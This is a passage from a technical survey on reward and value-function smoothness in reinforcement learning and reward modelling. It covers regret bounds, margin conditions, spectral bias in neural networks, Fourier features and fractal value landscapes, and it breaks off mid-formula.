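Luo and colleagues prove a related result for reward models. Their data are N comparisons, each between two answers to the same prompt, and they fit a deep neural network r̂ to the choices by maximum likelihood. They assume that the true reward r* has Hölder order β and that the input has d dimensions. They then bound the squared error of r̂, averaged over prompts and added up over answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of order

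d^(⌊β⌋+1) · (log N)² · N^(−β/(d+2β)) + √(log(1/δ)/N).

The symbol ⌊β⌋ means β rounded down, and δ is the probability that the comparisons are so unrepresentative that the bound fails. Halving the factor N^(−β/(d+2β)) in the first term takes 2^(2+d/β) times as many comparisons. When d = 10, this is 2¹² = 4,096 times as many if β = 1 and 2³ = 8 times if β = 10. Even an infinitely smooth reward would require 4 times as many.

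For a system that answers prompts, the relevant quantity is the regret, here the true reward lost by giving the answer that r̂ scores highest instead of the best one. Without further assumptions, the bound on the regret scales as the cube root of the squared error, so halving the bound requires reducing the squared error to one-eighth. Counting only the power of N, this takes about 69 billion times as much data if β = 1 and 512 times as much if β = 10.

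The factor d^(⌊β⌋+1) makes the gain from a higher β smaller than these figures suggest. At d = 10, the factor is 100 for β = 1 and 100 billion for β = 10. With this factor included, the bound for β = 10 is lower than the bound for β = 1 only if N exceeds about 10³⁶. A reward that meets the conditions for β = 10 also meets those for β = 1, up to a constant, so the slower rate for β = 1 gives the better guarantee on any realistic data set. These are upper bounds, and a network's actual error may be much smaller.

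The theorem also fits a system that writes its own answers less well than one that chooses from a short list. The full bound contains the square root of the number of possible answers, and Luo and colleagues require comparisons that cover all the answers reasonably well. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word answers.

### Are real rewards smooth enough?

All these rates depend on the reward actually being smooth. Besides their argument from human design, Maran and colleagues point to physics, where the equations for heat, waves and electromagnetic fields have infinitely differentiable solutions under suitable boundary conditions. But these equations describe how states change, and a designer can still choose a reward that jumps as the state changes smoothly. For example, the reward for heating water could be 1 at 100 °C and 0 below it, even though the water heats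 up gradually.

Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues describe a task of this sort in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021), an earlier version of their paper on the coarse-grained slope. A swimmer moves along a line against a current. The episode ends with a small reward if the swimmer drifts back to −1 and a larger one if it reaches 1. The swimmer's next position depends continuously on its current position and its effort, but the reward jumps at both ends.

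Engineers write both smooth and abrupt rewards, as examples from control, drug design and pricing show, so a reward isn't necessarily smooth just because a person designed it.

The argument from design doesn't apply to reward models, because nobody wrote the true reward as a formula. Luo and colleagues simply assume that it has order β, and note in the same paper that assumptions about an unknown reward are often impossible to verify in practice.

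Replacing a jump with a steep ramp makes L finite, but the guarantee is then very weak. For actions on a line, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give the best possible regret over K rounds as K^(2/3) · L^(1/3), up to constants and logarithms. Replacing a unit jump with a ramp of width 0.001 gives L = 1,000. After 1,000 rounds, the formula gives 100 × 10 = 1,000, which is no better than losing the maximum of 1 in every round. If the agent doesn't know L, L^(1/3) becomes √L, and the result is about 3,200.

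### When the best answer is clearly better

Each of these theorems gives an upper bound on regret when the reward is smooth. If the reward has a jump, the theorem doesn't apply, but learning may still succeed. In the swimming task, the optimal Q-function has jumps, so its true Lipschitz constant is infinite. Gottesman and colleagues still ran an algorithm on this task that takes a Lipschitz constant as input. Over 50 episodes, the algorithm earned the most reward when they set the constant to about 1, close to the largest coarse-grained slope. It explored too much with much larger values and too little with much smaller ones.

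The margin condition of Luo and colleagues identifies another property that helps a learner. Call a prompt a close call if the best answer would beat a given rival with a probability of at most 1/2 + t. The condition limits the share of close calls to

c · t^(κ/(1−κ)),

where c is a constant and κ, between 0 and 1, measures how clear the preferences are. With c = 1 and t = 0.1, at most 10% of prompts can be close calls if κ = 1/2, and at most one in a billion if κ = 0.9.

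Under this condition, the regret bound is the squared error raised to the power 1/(3−2κ) instead of 1/3. The table shows how much data is needed to halve the regret bound at d = 10, again counting only the power of N.

| Margin parameter κ | Power of the squared error | Data if β = 1 | Data if β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no condition) | 1/3 | 69 billion times | 512 times |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 17 million times | 64 times |
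| close to 1 | close to 1 | about 4,096 times | about 8 times |

The improvement arises because the system only has to rank the best answer first. If the best answer leads by 1, errors of 0.4 in each score can't change the choice, but they can easily reverse a lead of 0.1. A large gap between two answers to the same prompt therefore helps, even if the answers differ by a single word and the gap makes the reward very steep in edit distance. This part of the theory holds for any estimate of the reward and doesn't require smoothness, which affects only the size of the squared error.

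Smoothness across prompts can prevent a large margin. Suppose the prompts form a line from 0 to 1, and answer A leads answer B by s − 1/2 at prompt s. The lead changes gradually from −1/2 to 1/2, so it passes through zero, and a fraction 2t of the prompts have a gap of at most t. This corresponds to κ = 1/2. Suppose instead that A trails by 1 for s below 1/2 and leads by 1 from there on. Every prompt then has a gap of 1, so κ can be arbitrarily close to 1, but the reward jumps at s = 1/2.

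Luo and colleagues tested the effect of clear preferences in a simulation with ten-dimensional prompts, two possible answers and 16,384 training comparisons. They made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous by replacing the probability that one answer is preferred with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret was higher when more comparisons were ambiguous. They built the true reward from sine functions, which are infinitely smooth, so the experiment is evidence that the margin matters but doesn't test what happens when the reward jumps.

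### Theory with weaker assumptions

Some theorists avoid assumptions about the reward by giving the agent an easier target. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compare the agent with the best blurred action, which is a random choice from the window of actions within a distance h of some action. Blurring removes the effect of the secret number in their example, so the target becomes the window around 1/2, which an agent can find. The regret against this target is of order √(K/h), whatever the shape of the reward.

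If the reward is Lipschitz with constant L around the best action, replacing that action with a random one within distance h lowers the average reward by at most Lh per round. Choosing h to balance the total loss over K rounds, LhK, against the regret of √(K/h) relative to this blurred target gives K^(2/3) · L^(1/3), the usual Lipschitz rate. Because the argument uses smoothness only around the best action, the reward can jump elsewhere without affecting the result. *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (2022) adopts a similar target because competing with the exact best action is often impossible, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) recovers known rates for Lipschitz and Hölder rewards in the same way.

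However, the target can be too easy to meet. If the reward is 1 on a strip 0.01 wide and 0 elsewhere, the average reward over a window with h = 0.1 is only 0.05. An agent could meet this target and still miss 95% of the available reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) acknowledges that the blurred target may be weak in some problems.

Another approach allows jumps but assumes that they are rarely close together. *Efficient Online Proportional Sampling with Applications to Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) studies rewards that are constant between jumps and uses a 2017 result by Cohen-Addad and Kanade. If m jumps fall at independent random positions with probability densities of at most σ, the chance that any two are within ε of each other is at most m²σε. For ten jumps with σ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, that chance is at most 1%. When all the gaps are wider than 0.0001, there is a better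 than 99% chance that 70,000 uniformly random samples include at least one from every piece between two jumps. The single rewarded point violates the assumption because it amounts to two jumps at the same position.

In *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026) assume even less about the reward itself. They analyze an algorithm that repeatedly fits a Q-function to the reward plus γ times the best estimated value at the next state. The reward needs only to be upper semicontinuous, meaning its value at each point is at least as high as any limit it approaches from nearby points. The cart's reward meets this condition because it is 1 at position 1 itself.

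With a finite set of actions and sufficiently random transitions, the expected loss then shrinks as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of observed transitions. With continuous actions in d_A dimensions, the rate is N^(−β/(d_A+2β)) for β up to 2, and no learner can improve the exponent in general. The bound for reward models has the same formula, but β now describes the smoothness of the fitting errors instead of the reward. If the reward jumps as the action changes, the errors will usually be smooth only if the fitted Q-function has a matching jump. Haußmann and colleagues also assume that the algorithm searches a limited family of functions that contains the correct target at every round, so their result requires prior knowledge about the Q-function instead of a smooth reward.

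Bajaj and Nguyen (2024), in *DPO*, likewise restrict the functions that the learner considers, and they obtain a regret of order K^(5/6) in any number of dimensions. The Lipschitz exponent equals 5/6 at d = 4, so their rate is better only above four dimensions. Their proof still relies on smoothness, in the form of Lipschitz dynamics and a twice-differentiable score function.

Even the newer theorems leave out much of what practitioners do. SAC and TD3, two popular algorithms for continuous control, train repeatedly on stored data, which the analysis by Haußmann and colleagues doesn't cover. Rawat observes that reinforcement learning theory often trails practice by years and that there are no guarantees of reaching the best policy outside tabular settings, where the states and actions form a finite list. Even a theorem that does apply can be too weak to be useful in practice. The regret bound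 in *Local Linearity* includes a term of H^((2β+2d)/β), which is H²² for β = 1 and d = 10. For episodes of ten steps, this term is 10²², while the regret after K episodes cannot exceed K.

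## How neural networks fit a reward that jumps

The theorems for reward models and fitted Q-functions generally assume that the learner finds the best-fitting function in its class. In practice, the learner is a neural network trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training examples. A network can predict a jumping reward badly because it can't represent the jump, because training stopped before it fitted the jump, or because the data don't show where the jump is. A larger network helps with the first problem but not necessarily with the other two.

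### Representing a jump

A standard network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies an activation function to the results. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. These operations are all continuous, so a ReLU network always computes a continuous function, as Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, point out. No finite weights reproduce the cart's step exactly, but two ReLUs can approximate it with a ramp:

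r̂(x) = k · ReLU(x − 1 + 1/k) − k · ReLU(x − 1).

This function is 0 up to x = 1 − 1/k, then rises with slope k, and equals 1 from x = 1 onwards. With k = 100, the ramp starts at 0.99, and the squared error averaged over a track from 0 to 2 is only 0.0017. But the largest error doesn't shrink as the ramp gets steeper, because just to the left of x = 1 the ramp is almost 1 while the reward is 0. No continuous function can keep the error below 1/2 on both sides of the jump. Guarantees about how well networks fit a reward that jumps therefore concern the average error.

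With several inputs, a jump lies along a border between regions. Petersen and Voigtlaender give the example of predicting whether a material breaks under stress, where the inputs are forces and material properties. Let α be the smoothness of the border, graded on the same scale as the Hölder order β. For a reward that is constant on each side of the border, Petersen and Voigtlaender construct networks that achieve a root-mean-square error of ε with about

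ε^(−2(d−1)/α)

nonzero weights. At d = 10, halving the error takes about 262,000 times as many weights if α = 1, but only 4 times as many if α = 9. They prove that no ReLU network can improve on this exponent if its weights have limited precision.

High dimension matters less if the reward depends on the input only through a few smooth features. With m features, m replaces d in the formula, so for m = 2 and α = 1, halving the error takes 4 times as many weights.

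### How many samples a jump requires

Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively*, prove that deep ReLU networks can also learn such functions efficiently from noisy samples. Suppose the reward has Hölder order β within each region and the borders have order α. After N samples, the average squared error of the best-fitting network is at most of order

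max{N^(−2β/(2β+d)), N^(−α/(α+d−1))},

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning the reward inside the regions, and the second is the cost of locating the borders. No method can improve on these exponents in general. A pass-or-fail reward is constant inside each region, so for large N the border term dominates. Halving it at d = 10 takes 1,024 times as many samples if α = 1, 16 times as many if α = 3 and 4 times as many if α = 9.

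Many older methods do worse, including kernel regression, splines and Gaussian processes. They all predict with a weighted sum of the sampled rewards, and the weights depend on where the samples lie but not on the rewards. The same weights apply wherever the jump is, so near the jump the sum mixes rewards from both sides. A later paper by Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2020), *Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces*, shows that the error of these linear estimators can't shrink faster than N^(−α/(2α+d−1)). Halving that bound takes 2,048, 32 and 8 times as many samples, which is twice the factors above.

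Networks have the advantage because they apply one function to the result of another. If the reward is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside, the early layers can compute the distance from the center, which changes gradually. Later layers can then apply a steep ramp to that single number. The 2020 paper extends the result to networks with smooth activation functions, which can also form steep ramps.

Imaizumi and Fukumizu tested the theory on a function of two inputs with a jump along a straight line. They gave each method between 100 and 1,500 noisy samples. At every sample size, a network with three hidden layers of three units each had a lower error than two kernel methods and a Fourier series. However, they trained the network from 100 random starting points to reduce the risk of a poor fit.

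The theorem avoids that difficulty by assuming that training finds the network with the lowest squared error on the data. If training stops at an error Δ above that minimum, the bound also rises by Δ. The proof allows weights to grow at least as fast as N² because steep ramps need large weights. Gradient descent may take a long time to reach such weights.

### Why training fits the jump last

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit slow variation before fast variation. This tendency is called spectral bias, and *Spectral methods* (2026) credits two research groups with observing it at about the same time. It affects jumps because a jump contains variation at every speed. On a track from 0 to 2, the cart's reward is a sum of waves:

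r(x) = 1/2 − (2/π) · [sin(πx) + sin(3πx)/3 + sin(5πx)/5 + …].

The first wave completes one cycle over the length of the track, the second completes three, the third five, and so on. A learner that has fitted only the constant and the first wave predicts a reward of 0.40 at x = 0.95, where the true reward is 0. Fitting the first five waves lowers that prediction to 0.06, but the prediction at x = 0.99 is still 0.40. Correcting this error takes waves with up to about 61 cycles.

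Fast waves take longer to fit because predictions at different points depend on the same weights. A training step that raises the prediction at one point therefore raises predictions at nearby points too. If the remaining error is a slow wave, the nearby points need the same correction, and the steps reinforce each other. If it is a fast wave, they need opposite corrections, and the steps largely cancel.

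The neural tangent kernel measures this spillover. For two inputs, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's predictions with respect to its weights. In a very wide network the kernel stays almost constant during training. The error then splits into separate patterns, and Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, write the size of pattern i after training time t as

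|eᵢ(t)| = exp(−ηλᵢt) · |eᵢ(0)|.

Here η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that pattern, so a pattern with half the eigenvalue takes twice as long to learn. For inputs spaced evenly around a circle, the patterns are waves. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (Li and Pathak, 2021) reports that the eigenvalues of a ReLU network are roughly proportional to the inverse square of the frequency. Compared with a wave with one cycle, a wave with 9 cycles then takes about 81 times as long to learn, and one with 61 cycles about 3,700 times as long.

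Together, the waves above 61 cycles account for less than 1% of the variance of the cart's reward, so the training loss looks nearly flat long before the network has fitted them. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that fast-varying errors often remain after the loss has effectively stopped falling.

The proofs cover less than the experiments. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) traces the first formal proofs to two-layer networks with very many units and uniformly distributed inputs, with later extensions to other input distributions. When the kernel is constant and training minimizes squared error, the network's predictions are a weighted sum of the sampled rewards, and the weights don't depend on those rewards. The network is then a linear estimator, so it loses the advantage that Imaizumi and Fukumizu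 prove for deep networks on piecewise smooth functions. An ordinary network's kernel changes during training, so it may do better, but neither the constant-kernel theory nor Imaizumi and Fukumizu's shows by how much.

### Networks that were large enough but didn't fit

Two reinforcement learning experiments separate training from the other possible causes of a poor fit. Yang and colleagues used a task in which the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the reward equals the state. The reward is smooth, but the two actions change the state in complicated ways, and the optimal long-term value varies rapidly. A four-layer network with 400 units per layer fitted these values poorly after 400 epochs (passes through the training data).

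The fit was still poor when the researchers trained the network directly on the correct values, so the usual way of learning values was not the cause. A 12-layer network did no better. The original four-layer network fit well after 2,000 epochs, which shows that it could represent the function but needed more training. The experiment involved rapid but mostly gradual variation, so it supports the general account of spectral bias more directly than any claim about jumps.

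In Li and Pathak's example, the reward changes abruptly as an agent moves around a 64 by 64 grid, where 25% of the squares are lava and 10% are walls. The agent receives −1 for each step on lava, 1 for each step on a goal square and 0 elsewhere, and 20% of its moves are random. Li and Pathak computed the optimal Q-values exactly and trained a three-layer network with 256 units per layer to reproduce them.

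The network was trained on the correct value of every action in every square, so it had no unseen cases to predict, and it had more weights than values to fit. Its predictions still blurred neighboring squares together and failed to separate important high-value and low-value states. Li and Pathak conclude that an agent using these predictions couldn't find its way through narrow corridors between lava squares. The network was predicting long-term value, which depends on the layout of the whole grid as well as on the reward in each square.

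More training can, in principle, remove this kind of blurring. But reinforcement learning often alternates between collecting data and updating the network, and Yang and colleagues point out that this limits how many updates the network receives before its data and targets change.

### Fourier features and their cost

Another remedy is to give the network Fourier features, such as sin(2πbx) and cos(2πbx) for many values of b, in addition to the position x. With b = 30, a feature rises from its lowest to its highest value over a distance of about 0.017, so later layers can build a steep change from it without very large weights. Designers usually draw the values of b at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and training may then adjust them.

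Both groups found that this worked on their examples. Yang and colleagues' version fitted the rapidly varying values after 400 epochs instead of 2,000. Li and Pathak's version, with σ = 3 and about the same number of weights as the ordinary network, reproduced the values on the lava grid exactly.

The cost is that each sample becomes less informative about its neighbors. Li and Pathak derive the kernel of a two-layer network with Fourier features for inputs on a unit sphere. At a distance D between two inputs, it equals

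(2 − D²/2) · exp(−σ²D²/2).

When training corrects the prediction at one input, the prediction at another input 0.5 away changes 94% as much if σ = 0.1, 30% as much if σ = 3, and less than 0.001% as much if σ = 10. A large σ therefore makes jumps easy to fit because it removes much of the generalization that a smoothness assumption provides.

The two groups disagree about why Fourier features help on larger tasks. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary networks miss real detail in the values. Li and Pathak think the main problem is noise, because a network learning Q-values trains on targets it partly computes itself. They mostly used a σ of 0.01 or less to make the network smoother, and report clearly better results than an ordinary network on 6 of 8 simulated control tasks.

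*Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs and found that both ended up with similarly high frequencies, almost regardless of the initial σ, because the weights inside the waves grew during training. Networks that began with low frequencies therefore didn't stay smooth. This favors Yang and colleagues' explanation but doesn't rule out a benefit from smoothness early in training.

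The high frequencies made the agents more sensitive to errors in their observations. When the researchers added moderate random noise to the observations after training, agents with Fourier features did no better than ReLU agents. On a task with a running four-legged robot, for example, the ReLU agent scored about 400 late in training and the Fourier agent about 250, even though the Fourier agent had scored higher with little noise. On average, the same noise changed the Fourier networks' internal representations more than five times as much as the ReLU networks'.

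In a simpler test of how networks handle unseen states, Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained them on the true long-term values of *Mountain Car* in some regions of the state space and held back others. The network with high-frequency Fourier features fitted the training regions more precisely than the ReLU network, but only the ReLU network predicted the held-back regions well.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, made the Fourier agents more robust to noise, but ReLU agents with the same penalty did at least as well on all eight tasks. Mavor-Parker and colleagues conclude that Fourier features still generalize less well.

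### Does the bias persist in newer architectures?

Recent work finds spectral bias in many kinds of network, though its strength varies. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* explains that smooth activation functions strengthen the bias, while ReLUs weaken it because they allow corners. But changing the activation function did not give good results in *FreIE* (2025), which finds the bias in both linear and nonlinear time-series models.

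Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) learn their activation functions from the data. According to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026), this gives them control over the frequencies they represent. But *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that spectral bias returns when successive data points are correlated.

For text, sensitivity is a more relevant property than frequency. It measures how often changing one token changes the output. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity. It cites a 2024 study by Hahn and Rofin, which found that transformers have difficulty learning highly sensitive functions because the solutions are sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights make them inaccurate. A reward that changes when someone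 inserts "not" is sensitive to that word, but it may be far easier to learn than a function whose output depends on almost every token.

None of these papers tests a reward model, so they don't show how large the effect is for learned rewards. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the bias as useful regularization in some tasks and an obstacle in others that depend on fine detail. A network that doesn't fit the fast variation in a set of scores will predict the true reward better if that variation is mostly judges' mistakes, and worse if it comes from a real threshold.

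### Finding the border from scattered samples

Even perfect training can't determine exactly where between two neighboring samples the reward jumps. Suppose 10,000 samples are evenly spread over a cube with sides of length 1. In one dimension, neighboring samples are 0.0001 apart. In ten dimensions, there are only 10,000^(1/10), or about 2.5, samples along each side, so neighbors are about 0.4 apart.

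How much this matters depends on what is known in advance about the border. If the reward is known to depend only on whether the first coordinate exceeds some unknown value, every sample helps to locate the jump. With 10,000 random samples, the gaps along that coordinate average 0.0001 in any number of dimensions. If the border can bend anywhere, only nearby samples help, and they locate it only to within roughly the spacing between samples. For a border through the middle of the cube, the uncertain strip extends about 0.2 to each side and contains about 40% of the volume.

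The bound from Imaizumi and Fukumizu also falls as the border gets smoother. With d = 10 and N = 10,000, its border term N^(−α/(α+d−1)) is 0.4 for α = 1 and 0.01 for α = 9, before constants and logarithms. Even when the reward jumps, a smooth border is easier to find because samples near one part of it help locate the next part.

Fourier features don't solve this problem. With samples 0.4 apart, many fast waves agree at every sample and differ in between, so the data can't determine which wave is right. A network that can represent all of them may fit the samples perfectly and still be wrong between them.

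Useful features can help much more. If the reward depends on only two known features, 10,000 samples spread evenly over their values are about 0.01 apart. A reward model for text may get such features from the language model it is built on, if that model's embeddings of "safe" and "not safe" are far apart.

### Comparisons that miss the border

Comparisons make the border harder to find because each one records only which of two cases a judge preferred. Suppose the border runs through the middle of the ten-dimensional cube, with a reward of 0 on one side and 1 on the other. About half of all random pairs have one case on each side. Each of these pairs shows which case has the higher reward, but the two cases are usually far apart, so a single pair does little to locate the border.

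Two close cases on opposite sides of the border would locate it much better, but such pairs are extremely rare. The chance that two random cases lie within 0.1 of each other in every coordinate is at most about one in ten million. Only about one in twenty of these pairs straddles the border, so at most about one pair in 200 million is useful. Drug designers face a similar difficulty with activity cliffs, which are pairs of nearly identical molecules with very different potency.

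Two replies to the same prompt have more in common than two random inputs, but they usually differ in many words. If a judge prefers one of them, the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. Someone can deliberately create a close pair, for example by inserting "not" into a reply, but only after guessing that the reward might jump there.

Noise increases the number of judgments needed to detect a jump. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better side of a unit jump only 73% of the time, so it takes about 19 judgments of the same pair before the difference from an even split is twice the standard error.

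The training loss doesn't determine the learned reward between the compared cases. A network with spectral bias will usually connect the two sides with a gradual slope, so the learned reward is too high just below the threshold and too low just above it. The slope resembles the straight line between the cart's samples at 0.8 and 1.2.

Comparisons may not even determine how far the learned reward rises between two positions. If a judge compares positions 0.8 and 1.2 once and picks 1.2, the loss is 0.31 when the learned rewards differ by 1 and 0.007 when they differ by 5. A wider gap always reduces the loss, so a network that can fit each pair separately keeps widening it until training stops or a penalty on the weights prevents further growth. The average slope between the two positions is 2.5 at a gap of 1 and 12.5 at a gap of 5, but the network has learned nothing more about where the jump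 is.

A low average error can hide these mistakes. The theorems of Imaizumi and Fukumizu assume that every part of the input space has a positive chance of appearing in the data, and they average the error over the data distribution. Replies sampled from a language model can leave large parts of the space almost empty. If the learned reward is wrong by 1 on 0.1% of cases and correct on the rest, its mean squared error is only 0.001. But if it is too high in those cases, an agent trained on it has an incentive to produce them.

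## How smoothness passes from rewards to long-term value

Agents that plan ahead learn long-term values, so the smoothness of V and Q matters to them at least as much as the smoothness of the reward. The two can differ a great deal. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the reward was simply the state, and the optimal value still varied rapidly. The outcome depends on how fast the environment drives nearby states apart and how fast discounting shrinks the weight of later rewards. (The issue doesn't arise for a language model that earns a single reward for a whole reply.)

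### A bound for a fixed policy

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, the reward has Lipschitz constant L, and one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most M. (This M is unrelated to the constant that limited gradients earlier.) Start two runs a distance h apart. After n steps they are at most Mⁿh apart, so their rewards at that step differ by at most L · Mⁿh. Discounting multiplies this difference by γⁿ. Adding up all the steps gives

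|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L · h · (1 + γM + (γM)² + …) = L/(1 − γM) · h,

provided that γM is below 1. The value function then has a Lipschitz constant of at most L/(1 − γM). With L = 1, M = 1.05 and γ = 0.9, this is 1/0.055, or about 18.

*On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) proves the same bound for random transitions. In this case, M only has to limit the expected distance between the two runs when the same chance events affect both.

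The bound is very sensitive to the discount factor. With M still at 1.05, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the constant from 18 to 400. At γ = 0.99, γM is about 1.04 and the bound no longer applies.

M depends on the policy as well as the environment, because a policy that reacts to the state turns a difference in state into a difference in action. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) uses a 2010 theorem by Rachelson and Lagoudakis that separates the two contributions. If the transitions have Lipschitz constant L_p and the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, the theorem gives M = L_p(1 + L_π).

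Maran and colleagues call the resulting condition, γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1, very demanding and often unrealistic. Practitioners usually choose γ close to 1, so the condition requires L_p below 1 or L_π near 0. An environment with L_p below 1 would bring any two states closer together when the agent takes the same action in both, and a policy with L_π near 0 hardly responds to the state. With L_p = 1 and γ = 0.99, the action may change by only about 0.01 per unit of distance between states. *DeepMDP* (2019) assumes that the transitions have a constant below 1/γ, and remarks that a more general framework for Lipschitz value functions is still lacking.

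Separating the policy from the environment can also make the condition stricter than necessary. Suppose the next state is s + a and the policy is a = −s/2. Then L_p = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so the theorem's M is 1.5. But the next state under this policy is s/2, so each step halves the distance between any two states. Harder and Peitz treat the policy as part of the environment, which gives the correct M of 0.5. A controller that stabilizes its system can therefore have a smooth value function even when the theorem's condition fails.

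The size of the constant matters when an agent learns by copying an expert. Maran and colleagues bound the resulting loss in return by the Lipschitz constant of the copying agent's Q-function, divided by 1 − γ, times the average distance between the two agents' actions. With a constant of 18 and γ = 0.9, an average distance of 0.01 could reduce the return by up to 1.8, compared with a return of 10 for a reward of 1 at every step.

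### When distances grow faster than discounting

If γM exceeds 1, the sum above grows without limit. In a bounded state space, however, two runs can never be further apart than the width of the space. Harder and Peitz use this bound to recover part of the result.

Take a space of width 1. Two runs that start a distance h apart need at least log(1/h)/log M steps to separate completely. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of each reward to h^β, where

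β = log(1/γ)/log M.

The value function is therefore Hölder of order β. With γ = 0.9 and M = 1.5, β is 0.26, so halving the bound requires a sample about 14 times as close. For L = 1, the bound is about 13.5 · h^0.26, so at a distance of 0.001 two values can differ by up to 2.2, out of a possible range of 10. With M = 1.05, the Lipschitz bound at the same distance is only 0.018. When γM = 1, the value function is Hölder of every order below 1, but the constant grows without limit as the order approaches 1.

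Simple examples reach these upper limits. In one by Maran and colleagues, the states run from −1 to 1, the reward equals the state, and each step multiplies the state by 1.15 until it reaches either end. At γ = 0.75, the slope of V at 0 is 1/(1 − 0.75 × 1.15), or 7.27, which equals the bound. At γ = 0.9, γM is 1.035 and the slope at 0 is infinite. The reward is the same straight line in both cases, so a smooth reward does not guarantee a smooth value function.

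Harder and Peitz give an example with an even sharper change. The states run from 0 to 1, the reward again equals the state, and each step raises the state to the power 1.5. State 1 stays fixed, and every state between 0 and 1 moves towards 0. At γ = 0.99, V(1) is 100, while V(0.999) is only about 15. The value function is continuous, but a learner would need samples extremely close to 1 to distinguish this steep region from a jump.

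V can also be rough over the whole state space. If each step takes x to 4x(1 − x) and the reward is x, V has no derivative at any point when γ is at least 1/2. Harder and Peitz credit this result to Yamaguti and Hata (1983). A single step can stretch a small distance by a factor of almost 4, but the long-run average factor is 2, and 2γ reaches 1 at γ = 1/2. The average rate of stretching is therefore sometimes more informative than the maximum.

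### Chaotic tasks and fractal landscapes

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures this average rate, so small distances between runs grow roughly as e^(λt) over t steps. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies tasks in which λ exceeds −log γ, so distances grow faster than discounting shrinks the rewards. This requires growth of more than about 11% per step at γ = 0.9 and about 1% at γ = 0.99. Chaotic systems and systems near an unstable balance point can both meet this condition.

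Under this condition, Wang and colleagues prove that V is Hölder of order −log γ/λ for a deterministic policy. This is the formula of Harder and Peitz with λ in place of log M. The policy's total discounted cost as a function of its parameters, J(θ), has the same order. Policy gradient methods train a policy by estimating the slope of J, which may not exist if the order is below 1. Wang and colleagues call such a landscape fractal because it can stay jagged at every magnification.

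The theorem guarantees a minimum level of smoothness, so it doesn't prove that J is rough in any particular task. If the cost is constant, J is flat however chaotic the motion is. Wang and colleagues expect roughness when γ is close to 1 and the cost continues to differ between runs that have separated. They also construct an example in which V is exactly as rough as the theorem allows.

They then tested three simulated control tasks, all with costs that change gradually. For each task, they drew random parameters for a small policy network, added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the parameters, and measured how much J varied. If J has order β, its variance shrinks roughly as σ^(2β). On a plot with logarithmic axes, a slope near 2 therefore indicates a Lipschitz function, and half the slope estimates β. These are the results at γ = 0.9:

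| Task | Fitted slope | Estimated order β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| Acrobot (two linked rods) | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The pendulum isn't chaotic, and its J was smooth. For the hopper, the cost curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8, uneven at 0.9 and completely jagged at 0.99, which Wang and colleagues describe as the most common setting. The acrobot's curve also became rougher as γ increased. The fitted slopes come from one randomly chosen policy per task, so they may not hold for other policies that training would visit.

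A finite horizon escapes the theorem. Wang and colleagues point out that J is smooth if the episode has a fixed number of steps and the dynamics are differentiable. With a differentiable cost and policy, J is then a finite sum of differentiable functions. The geometric series also stops after H steps, so the Lipschitz constant of V is at most

L · ((γM)^H − 1)/(γM − 1),

which is finite for any M. However, with L = 1, γ = 0.9 and M = 1.5, the bound is about 1,150 for 20 steps and 3 × 10¹³ for 100 steps. A finite horizon removes the infinite slopes but can leave extremely steep ones. The experiments themselves used only the first 1,000 steps to calculate J, and the acrobot's curve still looked jagged when the parameters changed in steps of about 10⁻⁷.

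Lowering γ makes the landscape smoother, but it also changes the agent's goal. A reward 20 steps away counts for 82% of its full amount at γ = 0.99 and for about 1% at γ = 0.8.

### How one jump becomes a staircase

When the reward jumps, the value function usually has more jumps than the reward. Suppose the cart now covers 0.2 per step, always moves right and stops after earning its first 1. As before, each step taken to reach the reward multiplies its value by 0.9. From x = 0.41, the cart passes 0.61 and 0.81 and reaches 1.01 on the third step, so V(0.41) = 0.9³ = 0.729. From x = 0.39, it reaches only 0.99 in three steps and needs a fourth, so V(0.39) = 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The reward is 0 at both positions, but V jumps between them, at x = 0.4.

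For positions below 1, the general formula is

V(x) = γ^⌈(1−x)/0.2⌉,

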